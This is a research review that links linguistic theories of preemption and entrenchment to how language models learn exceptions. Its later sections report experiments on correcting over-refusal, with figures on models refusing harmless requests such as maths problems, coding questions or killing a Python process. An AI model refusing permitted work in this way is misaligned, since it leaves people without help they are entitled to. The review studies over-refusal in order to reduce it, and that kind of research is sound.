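Ambridge and colleagues' 2015 study supported the opposite conclusion. They tested 72 children aged five and six, 72 aged nine and ten, and 72 young adults. Participants rated sentences on a scale of five faces, from sad to happy, which the children used to help a talking toy dog learn English. The ungrammatical sentences covered several constructions, including "Bart laughed the girl", "Lisa filled paper into the box" and "An hour was lasted by the film". Cartoons showed the events so that only the grammar was in doubt.

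The frequency of the competing construction had no detectable effect on the ratings at any age. The verb's overall frequency had an effect only in the two older groups. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that frequency, ratings fell by about 0.13 points among nine- and ten-year-olds and by 0.16 among adults.

Ambridge and colleagues analysed overall frequency and frequency in preempting sentences separately, because the two were too closely related to include together. This avoids unstable estimates, but it can't show that the effect of overall frequency comes from entrenchment alone, because the overall count includes the preempting sentences.

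The finding on preemption for errors like "Bart laughed the girl" is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated how often each verb appeared in each construction by classifying up to 100 sentences per verb, sampled from 200 million words of television subtitles. By their figures, periphrastic causatives make up only about 0.4% of verb uses. A typical sample would contain none, so the study had little chance of detecting their effect. Datives, as in "carried the box to Lisa", are a better test. Ambridge and colleagues cite an earlier study of errors like "I said her no", which found a clear effect of preemption after controlling for entrenchment.

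In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalysed earlier studies with conflicting conclusions. They replaced simple counts with measures of how strongly each verb favours particular constructions. For errors like "She poured the cup with water", entrenchment and preemption each nearly always predicted the ratings when tested alone, but the researchers could rarely separate their effects.

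Errors with "un-" were more useful for separating entrenchment from preemption because the two counts don't overlap. For "unsqueeze", uses of "squeeze" count as entrenching evidence, while uses of a different word, such as "release", count as preempting evidence. Entrenchment and preemption had separate effects in these studies. A combined analysis of all the studies found both effects reliable, and preemption appeared to grow stronger with age.

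It can be hard to say what counts as a competing form. Ambridge quotes an argument that nothing really competes with "unsqueeze". Adults might say "loosen", "let go" or "ease up", but none of these necessarily means reversing a squeeze. And people say "unwrap" even though they could say "take the wrapper off". Ambridge asked adults to suggest alternatives to each form, so that competition could be measured rather than assumed.

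Testing more languages has not removed the overlap between entrenchment and preemption. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* reports ratings from children and adults who spoke English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew or K'iche', a Mayan language. Frequency affected ratings at all ages in the first four languages, but the researchers could not separate the two effects. The K'iche' corpus was too small for a good test. Verb meaning also affected ratings in most of the languages.

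### Invented languages

*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest separation of the two processes in people. In five experiments, adults and children learned small artificial languages in which a verb or noun came with a particle, a short word that added to its meaning. In a version designed for children, "squeako" meant a mouse, and the particle showed whether there was one mouse or many.

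Some words never appeared with a particular particle during training, and participants later rated the missing combination. One group had heard those words with a different particle that meant the same as the missing one, which is preempting evidence, like hearing "She made him laugh". Another group had heard them only with particles that meant something else, which is like hearing "He laughed". Both groups also rated combinations with words they had not heard in training, to show how acceptable a combination seemed without any evidence against it.

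In all five experiments, the preemption group rated the missing combinations lower than the ones with new words, but the entrenchment group never did. Three of the experiments provided evidence against an entrenchment effect, and the other two were inconclusive about it.

These experiments show that preemption can work on its own, which no study of real verbs could show as cleanly. They are weaker evidence that entrenchment never works. Adults have heard "laugh" thousands of times, and an effect too small to notice after a short course in an artificial language could still matter after that much exposure. The separate effects with "un-" words are another reason not to rule out entrenchment.

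### Preemption in 14 language models?

Language models also learn exceptions to general patterns. In 2023, Cara Leong and Tal Linzen compared people's ratings of passives such as "Five days was lasted by the vacation" with the probabilities that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave to the same sentences. The ratings and probabilities agreed closely. Verbs that were less common in the passive also tended to be less acceptable in it. This gave some support to entrenchment but did not explain why a few verbs were so unacceptable.

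Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, report evidence for preemption in 14 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested 120 verbs, 80 of them datives such as "donate" and "give", in five pairs of sentences each. For each sentence they computed the average surprisal of its words. A word's surprisal is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives it, so halving P adds one bit. They then subtracted the average for the usual form ("donated the books to the library") from the average for the unusual one ("donated the library the books").

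The gap was largest for verbs that strongly favour one form. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it averaged 2.41 bits for those verbs, 1.12 for verbs with a weaker preference and 0.33 for verbs that are common in both forms. It also correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences, taken from a dataset of 50,000 choices between dative sentences. Across a series of models of different sizes trained on the same data, the correlation rose from 0.52 for the smallest to 0.78 for the largest.

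To separate entrenchment from preemption, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that had one dominant competing form with 20 that didn't. The two groups had similar overall frequencies, but the gap was 2.36 bits for verbs with a dominant competitor and 0.91 bits for the others. Across verbs, the gap also depended much more on a "preemption score", roughly the share of a verb's uses that take its usual form, than on the verb's total frequency.

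This comparison is biased against entrenchment, which concerns uses that a learner hasn't encountered. "Give" is very common but appears in both forms, so entrenchment doesn't predict that "gave the library the books" will sound bad. Including such verbs in the analysis makes total frequency look like a poor predictor. The preemption score falls as the unusual form becomes more common, so a model could produce much of the same pattern just by giving higher probabilities to forms that appeared more often in its training data.

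The score has a further problem for causative verbs. According to an appendix, periphrastic causatives went into a separate category, and the comparison was between transitive and intransitive uses. "He laughed" therefore seems to have been treated as the competitor of "She laughed him", although it should count only as evidence for entrenchment. Guo and colleagues say that including the periphrastic sentences hardly changed the scores.

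They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on extra sentences containing ten of the dative verbs, and measured how the gap changed.

| Extra training sentences | Change in the gap, in bits |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues argue that a model that only tracked frequency would respond equally to more examples of either form, so the larger effect of the usual form is evidence of preemption. They concede that the difference could also come from the original training data, in which the usual forms were already dominant. The table also shows that making the unusual form three times as frequent helped it less than making the two forms equally frequent. This is harder to explain, because it should have helped at least as much unless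 the unusual form was still the rarer one afterwards.

Some details in the paper are also wrong. Guo and colleagues credit one of their human datasets, and the design for comparing verbs with and without a competitor, to "Winkler et al. (2015)", which is listed in their references as a study of attention and judgments of frequency and duration. The work they describe is by Robenalt and Goldberg, whom the text names, but their paper is missing from the references. The verb "return" is in the strongest category in one appendix and the middle one in another. In a table of verbs on which the model and people disagree, the values are labelled regression residuals, but each is the gap in bits minus a proportion of human choices (for "cable", 1.82 − 0.51 = 1.31). None of these errors overturns the main results, but they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the finer distinctions.

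### Measuring the error itself

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. Guo and colleagues' measure compares two sentences, and their fine-tuning directly trains the model on one of them. The gap between the two can therefore grow without the error becoming any less likely.

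Suppose the unusual form starts with a surprisal of 6 bits per word and the usual form with 5. Fine-tuning on the usual form lowers its surprisal to 4.1 bits. It also lowers the unusual form's surprisal to 5.8 bits, because the two forms share most of their words. The model is now more likely to produce the unusual form, which is the error, even though the gap between the forms has grown from 1 bit to 1.7, which suggests stronger avoidance. The loss in direct preference optimization has the same weakness, because it also depends on the difference between two responses.

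Wang and colleagues therefore measure only the probability of the error. They also point out that fine-tuning comes too late to show how a model first learned to avoid a form. GPT-2 already preferred "donated the books to the library" before Guo and colleagues gave it any extra sentences.

The objection to difference measures also applies to some of the human data. The 50,000 dative judgments are choices between two forms, and a person may strongly prefer one while finding the other perfectly acceptable. Ambridge and colleagues collected ratings of single sentences, which avoid this problem.

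### Removing sentences and training again

A better test is to remove chosen sentences from a body of text, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on a different version of the text. Researchers call this controlled rearing or filtered corpus training. Most earlier studies used it to find out what helps a model accept a rare form. For example, models can learn "a beautiful five days" partly from sentences such as "Six months is all I need", which also treat a plural as a single unit.

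In 2026, Leong and Linzen followed their study of passives with *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, which uses training data to investigate what stops a model from using a form. According to Wang and colleagues, it tests entrenchment as a whole and doesn't separate out the preempting sentences.

Wang and colleagues made that separation for six verbs that English speakers use without an object. They used about 26 million words of conversation between children and adults from CHILDES, and reduced each word to its basic form, so "laughed" and "laughing" became "laugh". The models had 115 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2. Each training run took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The researchers repeated each run five times from different random starting points.

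| Verb | Competing sentences, like "made him laugh" | All uses of the verb | Competing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 1,295 | 316,515 | 0.4% |
| laugh | 99 | 1,781 | 5.6% |
| cry | 49 | 6,166 | 0.8% |
| sleep | 33 | 8,614 | 0.4% |
| sneeze | 31 | 461 | 6.7% |
| smile | 15 | 724 | 2.1% |

They first checked that models trained on the full text had learned the right preferences. The models gave "Tommy make Mary laugh" a higher probability than "Tommy laugh Mary", showed the opposite preference for verbs such as "hit", and showed an intermediate preference for verbs such as "roll", which allow both forms.

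For "laugh", the researchers then removed all 99 competing sentences from one copy of the text, and from another copy they removed 99 other sentences with "laugh", such as "He laughed". The verb was equally common in both copies, so any difference between the models trained on them had to come from the kind of sentence removed. They tested each model on 100 errors like "Tommy laugh Mary", none of which appeared in CHILDES.

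If preemption works for single verbs, a model trained without "made him laugh" should assign the error a higher probability. The models generally assigned it a lower one. (One sentence in Wang and colleagues' results has the direction reversed, but the rest of the paper is consistent with a decrease.) The difference measure misleadingly suggested preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" in the same models, because the competing sentences had mainly made the correct form more likely.

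### Evidence for the error, or weaker evidence against it?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the competing sentences act as evidence for the error. Many verbs appear in both constructions, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". A model can learn from these verbs that the constructions are related, so seeing "made him laugh" may make "laughed him" more likely. This resembles how refusal spreads when training on one request changes a model's response to similar ones.

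Comparing the two edited texts doesn't establish this by itself. In an invented example, the error has a loss of 5.02 in the model trained without competing sentences and 5.00 in the one trained without an equal number of other sentences. A higher loss means a less likely sentence. If the loss with the full text were 5.00, removing the competing sentences would have made the error less likely, so they must have been evidence for it. If it were 5.05, removing either kind would have made the error more likely, so both kinds would be evidence against it, with the other sentences, such as "He laughed", having the stronger effect. That would be a form of entrenchment. Wang and colleagues don't report how likely the errors were in the models trained on the full text. Those figures would help to distinguish these possibilities.

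As a second kind of evidence, they tested the models during training on the full text, just before and just after each batch that contained a competing sentence. Changes in the loss on "Tommy laugh Mary" and on "Tommy make Mary laugh" were closely correlated, whereas preemption should push the two losses in opposite directions. This supports their explanation, but the competing sentence was a tiny part of each batch, which held about 8,000 words and punctuation marks. The two test sentences also share nearly all their words, so almost anything the model learned about "Tommy" or "Mary" would have moved both losses together.

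The results for single verbs are also somewhat fragile. For "smile", the experiment depended on 15 sentences in 26 million words. When Wang and colleagues repeated the work on text with normal word endings, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed to favour preemption.

Some of the removed sentences were not true competitors. Wang and colleagues counted constructions with "let" as well as "make", so "She let him sleep" would count as a competitor to "She slept him", although letting someone sleep is different from causing it. Boyd and Goldberg's participants ignored examples that were uninformative about the word in question. A test that mixes such examples with informative ones may underestimate preemption, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences they counted as competitors may not always compete.

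The result changed when Wang and colleagues removed the competing construction for every verb, 7,452 sentences in all, and compared this with removing the same number of other sentences. The error generally became more likely without the competing construction, as preemption predicts, though the effect was weak. They call this abstract preemption. Sentences like "She made him giggle" and "She made him cry" may together help a model avoid "She laughed him", even if "She made him laugh" does little on its own.

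They suggest that removing the construction altogether also removes the evidence linking it to the transitive, which could explain the different result. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They removed competing sentences only for the 174 verbs they had identified as intransitive and kept sentences like "She got the water to boil," so the models could still learn the link. Most of the six verbs still showed nearly as much preemption as before. The exception was "laugh," which stayed close to its result in the single-verb experiment.

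Boyd and Goldberg's participants also generalized from the words they had heard to similar ones, so abstract preemption may not be limited to language models. Most studies of people have tested for preemption one verb at a time, so they could have missed the abstract kind. Charles Yang's rival account likewise depends on how many verbs follow a pattern rather than how often a learner hears each one.

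The models may also lack information that people use. Preemption requires a learner to know what the speaker meant and what else the speaker could have said. A child who hears "She made him laugh" can often see who is laughing and why, but Wang and colleagues' models had only the words. They suggest adding descriptions of the scene to the training data, some of which CHILDES already contains. Much larger models may infer more about a speaker's meaning from text alone, but nobody has tested this by removing the competing sentences from such a model's training data. For refusals, the closest counterpart to those sentences would be examples of a model answering requests that closely resemble harmful ones. This is an analogy, and the grammar experiments can't show whether such examples would work the same way.

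## Correcting over-refusal with ordinary and with matched harmless examples

When a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, its developers can add answered requests to the training data and train it again. Ordinary requests, such as "How do I sort a list in Python?", take almost no effort to collect. Matched harmless examples, which share the topic and wording of a harmful request but not its intent, take more work to write. In the most direct comparison so far, 248 matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 ordinary ones did. The reason is less clear, because the two kinds of example differ in several ways.

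### What entrenchment and preemption would predict

If refusing is the rule, over-refusal is an overgeneralization of it, and answered requests are evidence against that overgeneralization. Under entrenchment, every answer to a harmless request should count against refusing harmless requests, whatever the topic, so twenty thousand answers about recipes, essays and sorting lists should eventually restore the refusal boundary. Under preemption, an answer should count only where the model could have expected a refusal. The answer about the Python process therefore helps show where refusals stop, because the model might well have refused, while the answer to the sorting question gives no information about this.

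This is a loose analogy, not an established result. Both hypotheses concern the uses of a single verb, and requests have no exact counterpart to a verb. Nobody designed the refusal experiments to test the analogy. But Bianchi and colleagues' models still refused many of XSTest's safe questions after training on 20,000 ordinary answers, which counts against entrenchment.

### Refusal triggers

Most harmful requests also contain harmless material. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers, involves deception, but making a video, promoting a product and asking for help are all harmless. Safety tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

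The researchers asked GPT-4o to extract the harmless events from each harmful training request. GPT-4o then rewrote the request, keeping those events and changing only what made it harmful. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers checked each rewritten request by sending it back to GPT-4o, and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o didn't answer.

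GPT-4o also produced three looser versions of each trigger. The closest kept every object and action and changed only the wording. The next could drop one object or action, and the loosest could drop any number. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

The table shows how often two models refused these requests before and after safety tuning. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3 that answered most harmful requests, and the other was the chat version of Llama 2. During tuning, answers to harmless requests had four times the weight of refusals.

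| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Reworded | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| One element dropped | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Several elements dropped | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

The Llama 3 results are the better evidence because that model refused hardly any of these requests before tuning, so the later difference between 71% and 45% must come from what it learned. Llama 2 refused the triggers more often than the loosest versions even before tuning, perhaps because those sound milder. In both models, refusals also spread well beyond the triggers. Rewording had almost no effect on the refusal rate, and Llama 3 still refused nearly half the requests that had lost several elements. When Llama 3 trained on refusals alone, it refused at least 96% of every kind of request.

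Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2's activations. The everyday chat requests that the model refused resembled the triggers more closely than the ones it answered did.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 ordinary ones

The researchers then paired the triggers with helpful answers to create matched harmless examples. They trained one copy of each model on refusals plus these 248 examples, and another on refusals plus about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

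| Test set | Before safety tuning | With ordinary examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Everyday chat (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database coding | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 86% | 1% | 8% |
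| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 85% | 0% | 2% |

Xue and colleagues' method brought refusals of harmless requests below the level before safety tuning in only two of 20 comparisons, across four combinations of model and training method with five harmless test sets each. This contradicts their claim that the method brought refusals below that level. In the table above, refusals never fell that low, and the model still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Their combined scores are also unreliable, since the same untuned Llama 3 scores 89.95 in one place and 70.72 in another.

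The ordinary examples may have done unusually badly here. The model refused 96% of school maths problems even though it had just trained on 22,000 everyday answers. Bianchi and colleagues' models trained on a similar number and kept their scores on general benchmarks. Something about the training in this experiment probably favoured refusal very heavily, which would exaggerate the advantage of the matched examples.

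A further run, using reinforcement learning, largely avoids this problem. With ordinary examples, the model refused none of the maths problems and 7% of everyday chat requests, but 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. With matched examples, it refused 57% of the hard prompts. As preemption would predict, the ordinary examples kept the model from refusing most ordinary requests but did not correct its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

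Matched examples also led to more harmful answers in all four combinations, on all three harmful test sets. Some increase was unavoidable, since a model that refuses nearly every request also refuses nearly every harmful one. That can't fully explain the reinforcement learning run, where the model went from answering 8% of SORRY-Bench requests to answering 25%. But the researchers counted refusals by keyword, so some of those answers may have been evasive rather than harmful.

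### A boundary inside one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same events, as a developer might want. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for political persuasion, paired with refusals.

The model wrote most of these refusals itself, under an instruction to refuse, and a separate classifier checked them. With one attempt per request, about 20% of the requests had no usable refusal. Further attempts with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%. The researchers wanted to keep the requests that failed at first because training may matter most for the requests a model is least likely to refuse.

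After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of requests for political persuasion, up from 9.47%. Outside politics, unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, and refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose from 2% to 74%. The model had learned a general readiness to refuse more than a boundary within politics, as would be expected if refusing had become the rule.

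To correct over-refusal, the researchers built boundary pairs. A generator took a harmful training request and wrote two requests about the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. One published pair concerns Australia's refugee policy in 2020. The harmless request is for an explanation of the Australian Border Force's role in the policy, and the harmful one is for an argument that the agency's enforcement was malicious. People preparing for a debate would want answers to both, so this boundary depends heavily on the developer's policy.

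The researchers added the harmless requests from about 5,000 pairs, with answers, to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones.

The improvement is much larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The loss of about four points is only slightly larger than that variation, but it is probably real, because two other comparisons, one with a different model, showed similar losses of 2.9 and 4.4 points.

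A later comparison, made after 12 passes, separates the effect of general harmless examples from that of boundary pairs. The general examples were 5,000 answered requests from SafeChain, a public safety dataset, so some may also have resembled harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest safe questions refused | Unsafe answers on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
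| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general examples | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Refusals, general examples and boundary pairs | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

The first row averages two runs and uses a slightly different set of refusals, so small differences from the other rows mean little. The large differences show that each kind of example corrected different errors. General examples removed most of the over-refusal on XSTest but left the model refusing half of the harmless political questions. Boundary pairs corrected nearly all of those refusals but had no effect on XSTest.

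The broad set of answers restored much of the boundary, which is partly good news about entrenchment. But it also reversed most of the improvement in general safety, raising unsafe answers from almost none to 18.5%, compared with 26.26% before any safety tuning. The boundary pairs caused no such loss of safety outside politics.

The source of the answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced SafeChain's answers, which another model had written, with Qwen's own answers to nearly the same requests, and checked that these weren't refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers increased somewhat. Differences in results between two datasets may therefore reflect the source of the answers as well as the choice of requests.

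The boundary pairs may also be easier to tell apart than real requests. In both pairs that the researchers publish as examples, the harmless half is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. A model could do well on pairs like these by answering questions and refusing instructions. One of the harmless questions also asks about a military coup in Pakistan in 2019, which never took place, so it would be better to object to the premise than to answer directly.

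The researchers also generated 11,955 harmless requests containing alarming words, and these sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. But the requests fall into 18 types that include many of XSTest's own, such as figures of speech and words with two meanings. XSTest is therefore a poor test of whether the improvement extends to other kinds of harmless requests that seem harmful.

### Datasets of answered lookalikes

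Matched examples are slow to write by hand, so researchers have used models to generate them. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced 16,000 lookalike requests in 44 categories. One model generates a request that sounds harmful, and a second classifies it as harmful or harmless. The request is kept only if at least one of several other models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. This procedure selects cases where a model could predict a refusal, and those cases should matter under preemption.

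Each answer in FalseReject describes a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answers the safe one in detail, and explains what would be wrong with the unsafe one. The researchers trained five small models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The table gives results for the largest, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Tulu 3 is a general instruction dataset, and OpenThoughts consists of worked reasoning.

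| Training data | FalseReject test: not refused | OR-Bench, hard subset: not refused | SORRY-Bench: safe responses | AdvBench: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 57% | 45% | 95% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| OpenThoughts | 97% | 98% | 33% | 17% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Adding FalseReject to the training data made the model trained on Tulu 3, which refused too often, more willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also made the model trained on OpenThoughts, which refused too rarely, much safer, although the added examples contained no plain refusals. So training on answers to such requests doesn't always encourage harmful answers. The FalseReject answers also explained what would make the request harmful, which may be why the second model became safer.

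The scoring is generous, however, because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful requests. Training on FalseReject teaches models to give this kind of answer. A model that answered every request this way would score 100% in every column without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding answered lookalikes (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) to training on harmful requests reduced over-refusal, but the model then refused fewer jailbreak prompts than it did after training on harmful requests alone. Their Llama 3.1 model initially refused 11% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on harmful requests alone raised that to 47%, while adding lookalikes to the same data brought it down to between 6% and 10%, with similar results for all four sources of lookalikes they tried. Refusals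 of jailbreak prompts rose from 53% to 81% with harmful requests alone, but only to between 70% and 74% when the data included lookalikes.

Their method also shows that superficial wording can cause a refusal. It repeatedly rewrites a harmless request, favouring the versions most likely to be refused. The model refused one resulting request, for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavor" at a party, but answered when the cake was "bold" and could "burst" instead. Matched examples can contain both alarming words like these and Xue and colleagues' triggers, which can be as bland as "Can you help me".

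*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on harmful examples, harmless lookalikes and a mixture of the two. Each version started from a Llama 3.1 model that had been trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions but had no safety tuning, and then trained on 2,400 examples.

| Examples | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
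|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with safe responses | 56% | 2% |
| Lookalikes with answers | 18% | 27% |
| Half of each | 28% | 4% |

The first version refused more than half of the harmless requests, all from over-refusal benchmarks, even though it had been trained on Alpaca's ordinary answers. Those answers came before the refusals, and they might have helped more if the model had been trained on both together. The mixture also compares well with much larger datasets. Training on WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples, including answered lookalikes, gave almost the same over-refusal rate (29%) but more than twice the rate of unsafe responses (11%).

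How the examples were chosen may account for part of this. Li and colleagues picked harmful requests, mainly short ones, that together covered as many kinds of risk as possible. They kept lookalikes only if a safety classifier flagged them and a stronger model then judged them harmless. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 lookalikes, so perhaps 9% were either harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful.

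None of these three datasets came with a test that replaced the lookalikes with the same number of ordinary requests. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer by varying the two kinds separately. They adjusted one layer of Llama 2 to move its activations for harmless requests away from the direction associated with refusal, without training on any answers. Before the adjustment, the model answered 61.5% of lookalikes across five test sets.

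Using 50 ordinary requests instead of 15 raised that figure from 89.5% to 89.6%, and using 50 lookalikes instead of 10 raised it from 89.7% to 90.5%. Ten lookalikes were nearly enough, and the number of ordinary requests hardly mattered. Every run included some lookalikes, so the results don't show what ordinary requests could do alone. The method also moves each request in proportion to how far it already lies along the refusal direction, so ordinary requests would have contributed little anyway.

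### Competition, closeness or contrast

Taken together, these experiments fit preemption better than entrenchment. They don't establish that competition between answering and refusing is what makes matched examples work.

Matched examples are also close to the lookalikes in the tests. By the similarity formula, training on an answer to one lookalike should reduce refusal of similar ones, whether or not the model was likely to refuse it beforehand. Matched examples may also help by providing contrast with harmful requests. If every harmful request in the training data concerns theft or weapons and every answered one concerns recipes or grammar, the model can tell them apart by topic without learning about intent. A matched example makes that rule fail because it shares its topic with a harmful request but is answered.

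One of Xue and colleagues' experiments helps distinguish these explanations. They repeated the training with the looser versions of the triggers as the answered examples, and measured how often the model refused everyday chat requests.

| Answered examples | Everyday chat requests refused | SORRY-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original triggers | 21% | 8% |
| One element dropped | 55% | 3% |
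| Several elements dropped | 60% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 57% | 1% |

Dropping a single element from the requests removed nearly all of the benefit. This points towards contrast, because the looser requests had lost part of their match with the harmful training requests. Competition doesn't easily explain the result, because the tuned Llama 3 had refused 64% of the looser requests and 71% of the original triggers, so an answer to either kind should have been about equally unexpected. Closeness to the test requests doesn't explain it either, since removing a detail from a request about a filing cabinet hardly makes it less like everyday chat. The result needs repeating, because such a small edit had such a large effect and the researchers don't report how much results vary between runs.

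A simple preemption account has trouble explaining the loss of correct refusals. On that account, an answer about the Border Force's role should make the model less likely to refuse that question without making it more willing to write an attack on the agency. Yet boundary pairs reduced refusals of the harmful requests in them. Wang and colleagues found something similar in grammar, where sentences that should have competed with an error seemed to act as evidence for it.

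In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments, general examples affected unsafe answers outside politics far more than the boundary pairs did, so the evidence does not establish that nearby answers are especially dangerous. Any answer may make a model somewhat more likely to answer other requests, with a matched example mostly affecting the harmful requests it resembles. The FalseReject results suggest that the content of the answer can outweigh this effect.

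### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate the effects of closeness and competition by choosing harmless examples that vary in one while holding the other steady. They would start with one safety-tuned model that over-refuses and a large pool of harmless requests. For each request, they would sample 20 responses to estimate how often the model refuses, and measure how similar the model's representation of the request is to its representations of a fixed set of test lookalikes. They would then form four groups of 250 requests, pair every request with an answer from the same source, and train a separate copy of the model on each group.

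| Added examples | Expected benefit if closeness matters | Expected benefit if competition matters |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the test lookalikes, usually refused | Large | Large |
| Close, usually answered | Large | Small |
| Distant, usually refused | Small | Moderate |
| Distant, usually answered | Small | Small |

Researchers should be able to find requests of every kind. Röttger and colleagues found that tiny changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer, so many refused lookalikes probably have similarly worded versions that the model already answers. For the distant group that the model refuses, researchers could use over-refusals on another subject. If the test lookalikes concern violence, for example, researchers could use questions about the private details of fictional characters.

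Training pushes against refusal in proportion to the model's current chance of refusing, so the refused groups could do better simply because they changed the model more. Researchers should therefore run the experiment once with normal training and once with the examples weighted so that all groups produce training steps of equal size. If the refused groups' advantage disappeared in the second version, it would be the ordinary result of learning more from larger errors. If it remained, that would be better evidence for the kind of inference that preemption describes.

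Testing whether contrast matters requires a separate experiment in which the researchers also control the safety tuning. They could write matched harmless examples for 500 harmful requests but include only 250 of those requests, with refusals, in the training data. One copy of the model would then train on the matched examples whose harmful partners are in the data, and another on those whose partners are missing. The researchers would have to check that both sets are equally close to the test lookalikes and that the model refuses them about equally often before the correction. If contrast matters, the first set should still reduce over-refusal more.

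In both experiments, the researchers should also train a copy of the model without any added examples, to show whether each group of examples reduces over-refusal or only increases it less than another group does. They should report refusals of lookalikes and of harmful requests separately. If only closeness matters, refusals of harmful requests should fall most for the requests most similar to the answered examples, whereas under preemption they should hardly fall.

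Each condition would need several runs with different random seeds, because López-Ávila and colleagues found differences of up to eight percentage points on XSTest between two seeds. The computing time would still be modest. Li and colleagues used about one hour of GPU time to train on 2,400 examples, so 50 runs of that size would use about 50 GPU hours.

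## Drawing conclusions from missing examples

Matched harmless examples show a model where refusal should stop, but somebody has to write them. In principle, a model could infer this limit from the refusals alone. If every refused request in the training data concerns hurting people, and none concerns killing weeds or computer processes, that gap may be evidence that refusal should stop at harm to people.

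The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the gap would be if the rule did cover the missing cases. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains this principle in terms of probability. Suppose the rule did cover harmless uses of "kill", and that they made up 5% of refused requests. A set of 20 refusals would still contain none of them 36% of the time, so their absence would be weak evidence. A set of 100 would contain none only 0.6% of the time.

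### Why the smaller category wins

Suppose a learner is deciding which of two categories of request to refuse. The small category contains 10 types of request, and the large one contains those 10 and 90 more. If examples come at random from the true category, any particular example that fits both has a probability of 1/10 under the small category and 1/100 under the large one. Three such examples have probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so they favour the small category by 1,000 to 1.

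This is the size principle. A category with |h| members gives a set of n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ if it contains them all and 0 otherwise. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the number game, a psychology experiment in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guess which others belong with them. Given 2, 16 and 4, people tend to think of powers of two, although all three numbers are also even. The range has 50 even numbers and only seven powers of two, so the number 2 alone favours powers of two by about 7 to 1, and all three numbers together favour them by about 364 to 1. It would be a suspicious coincidence if a program that picked even numbers at random produced three powers of two.

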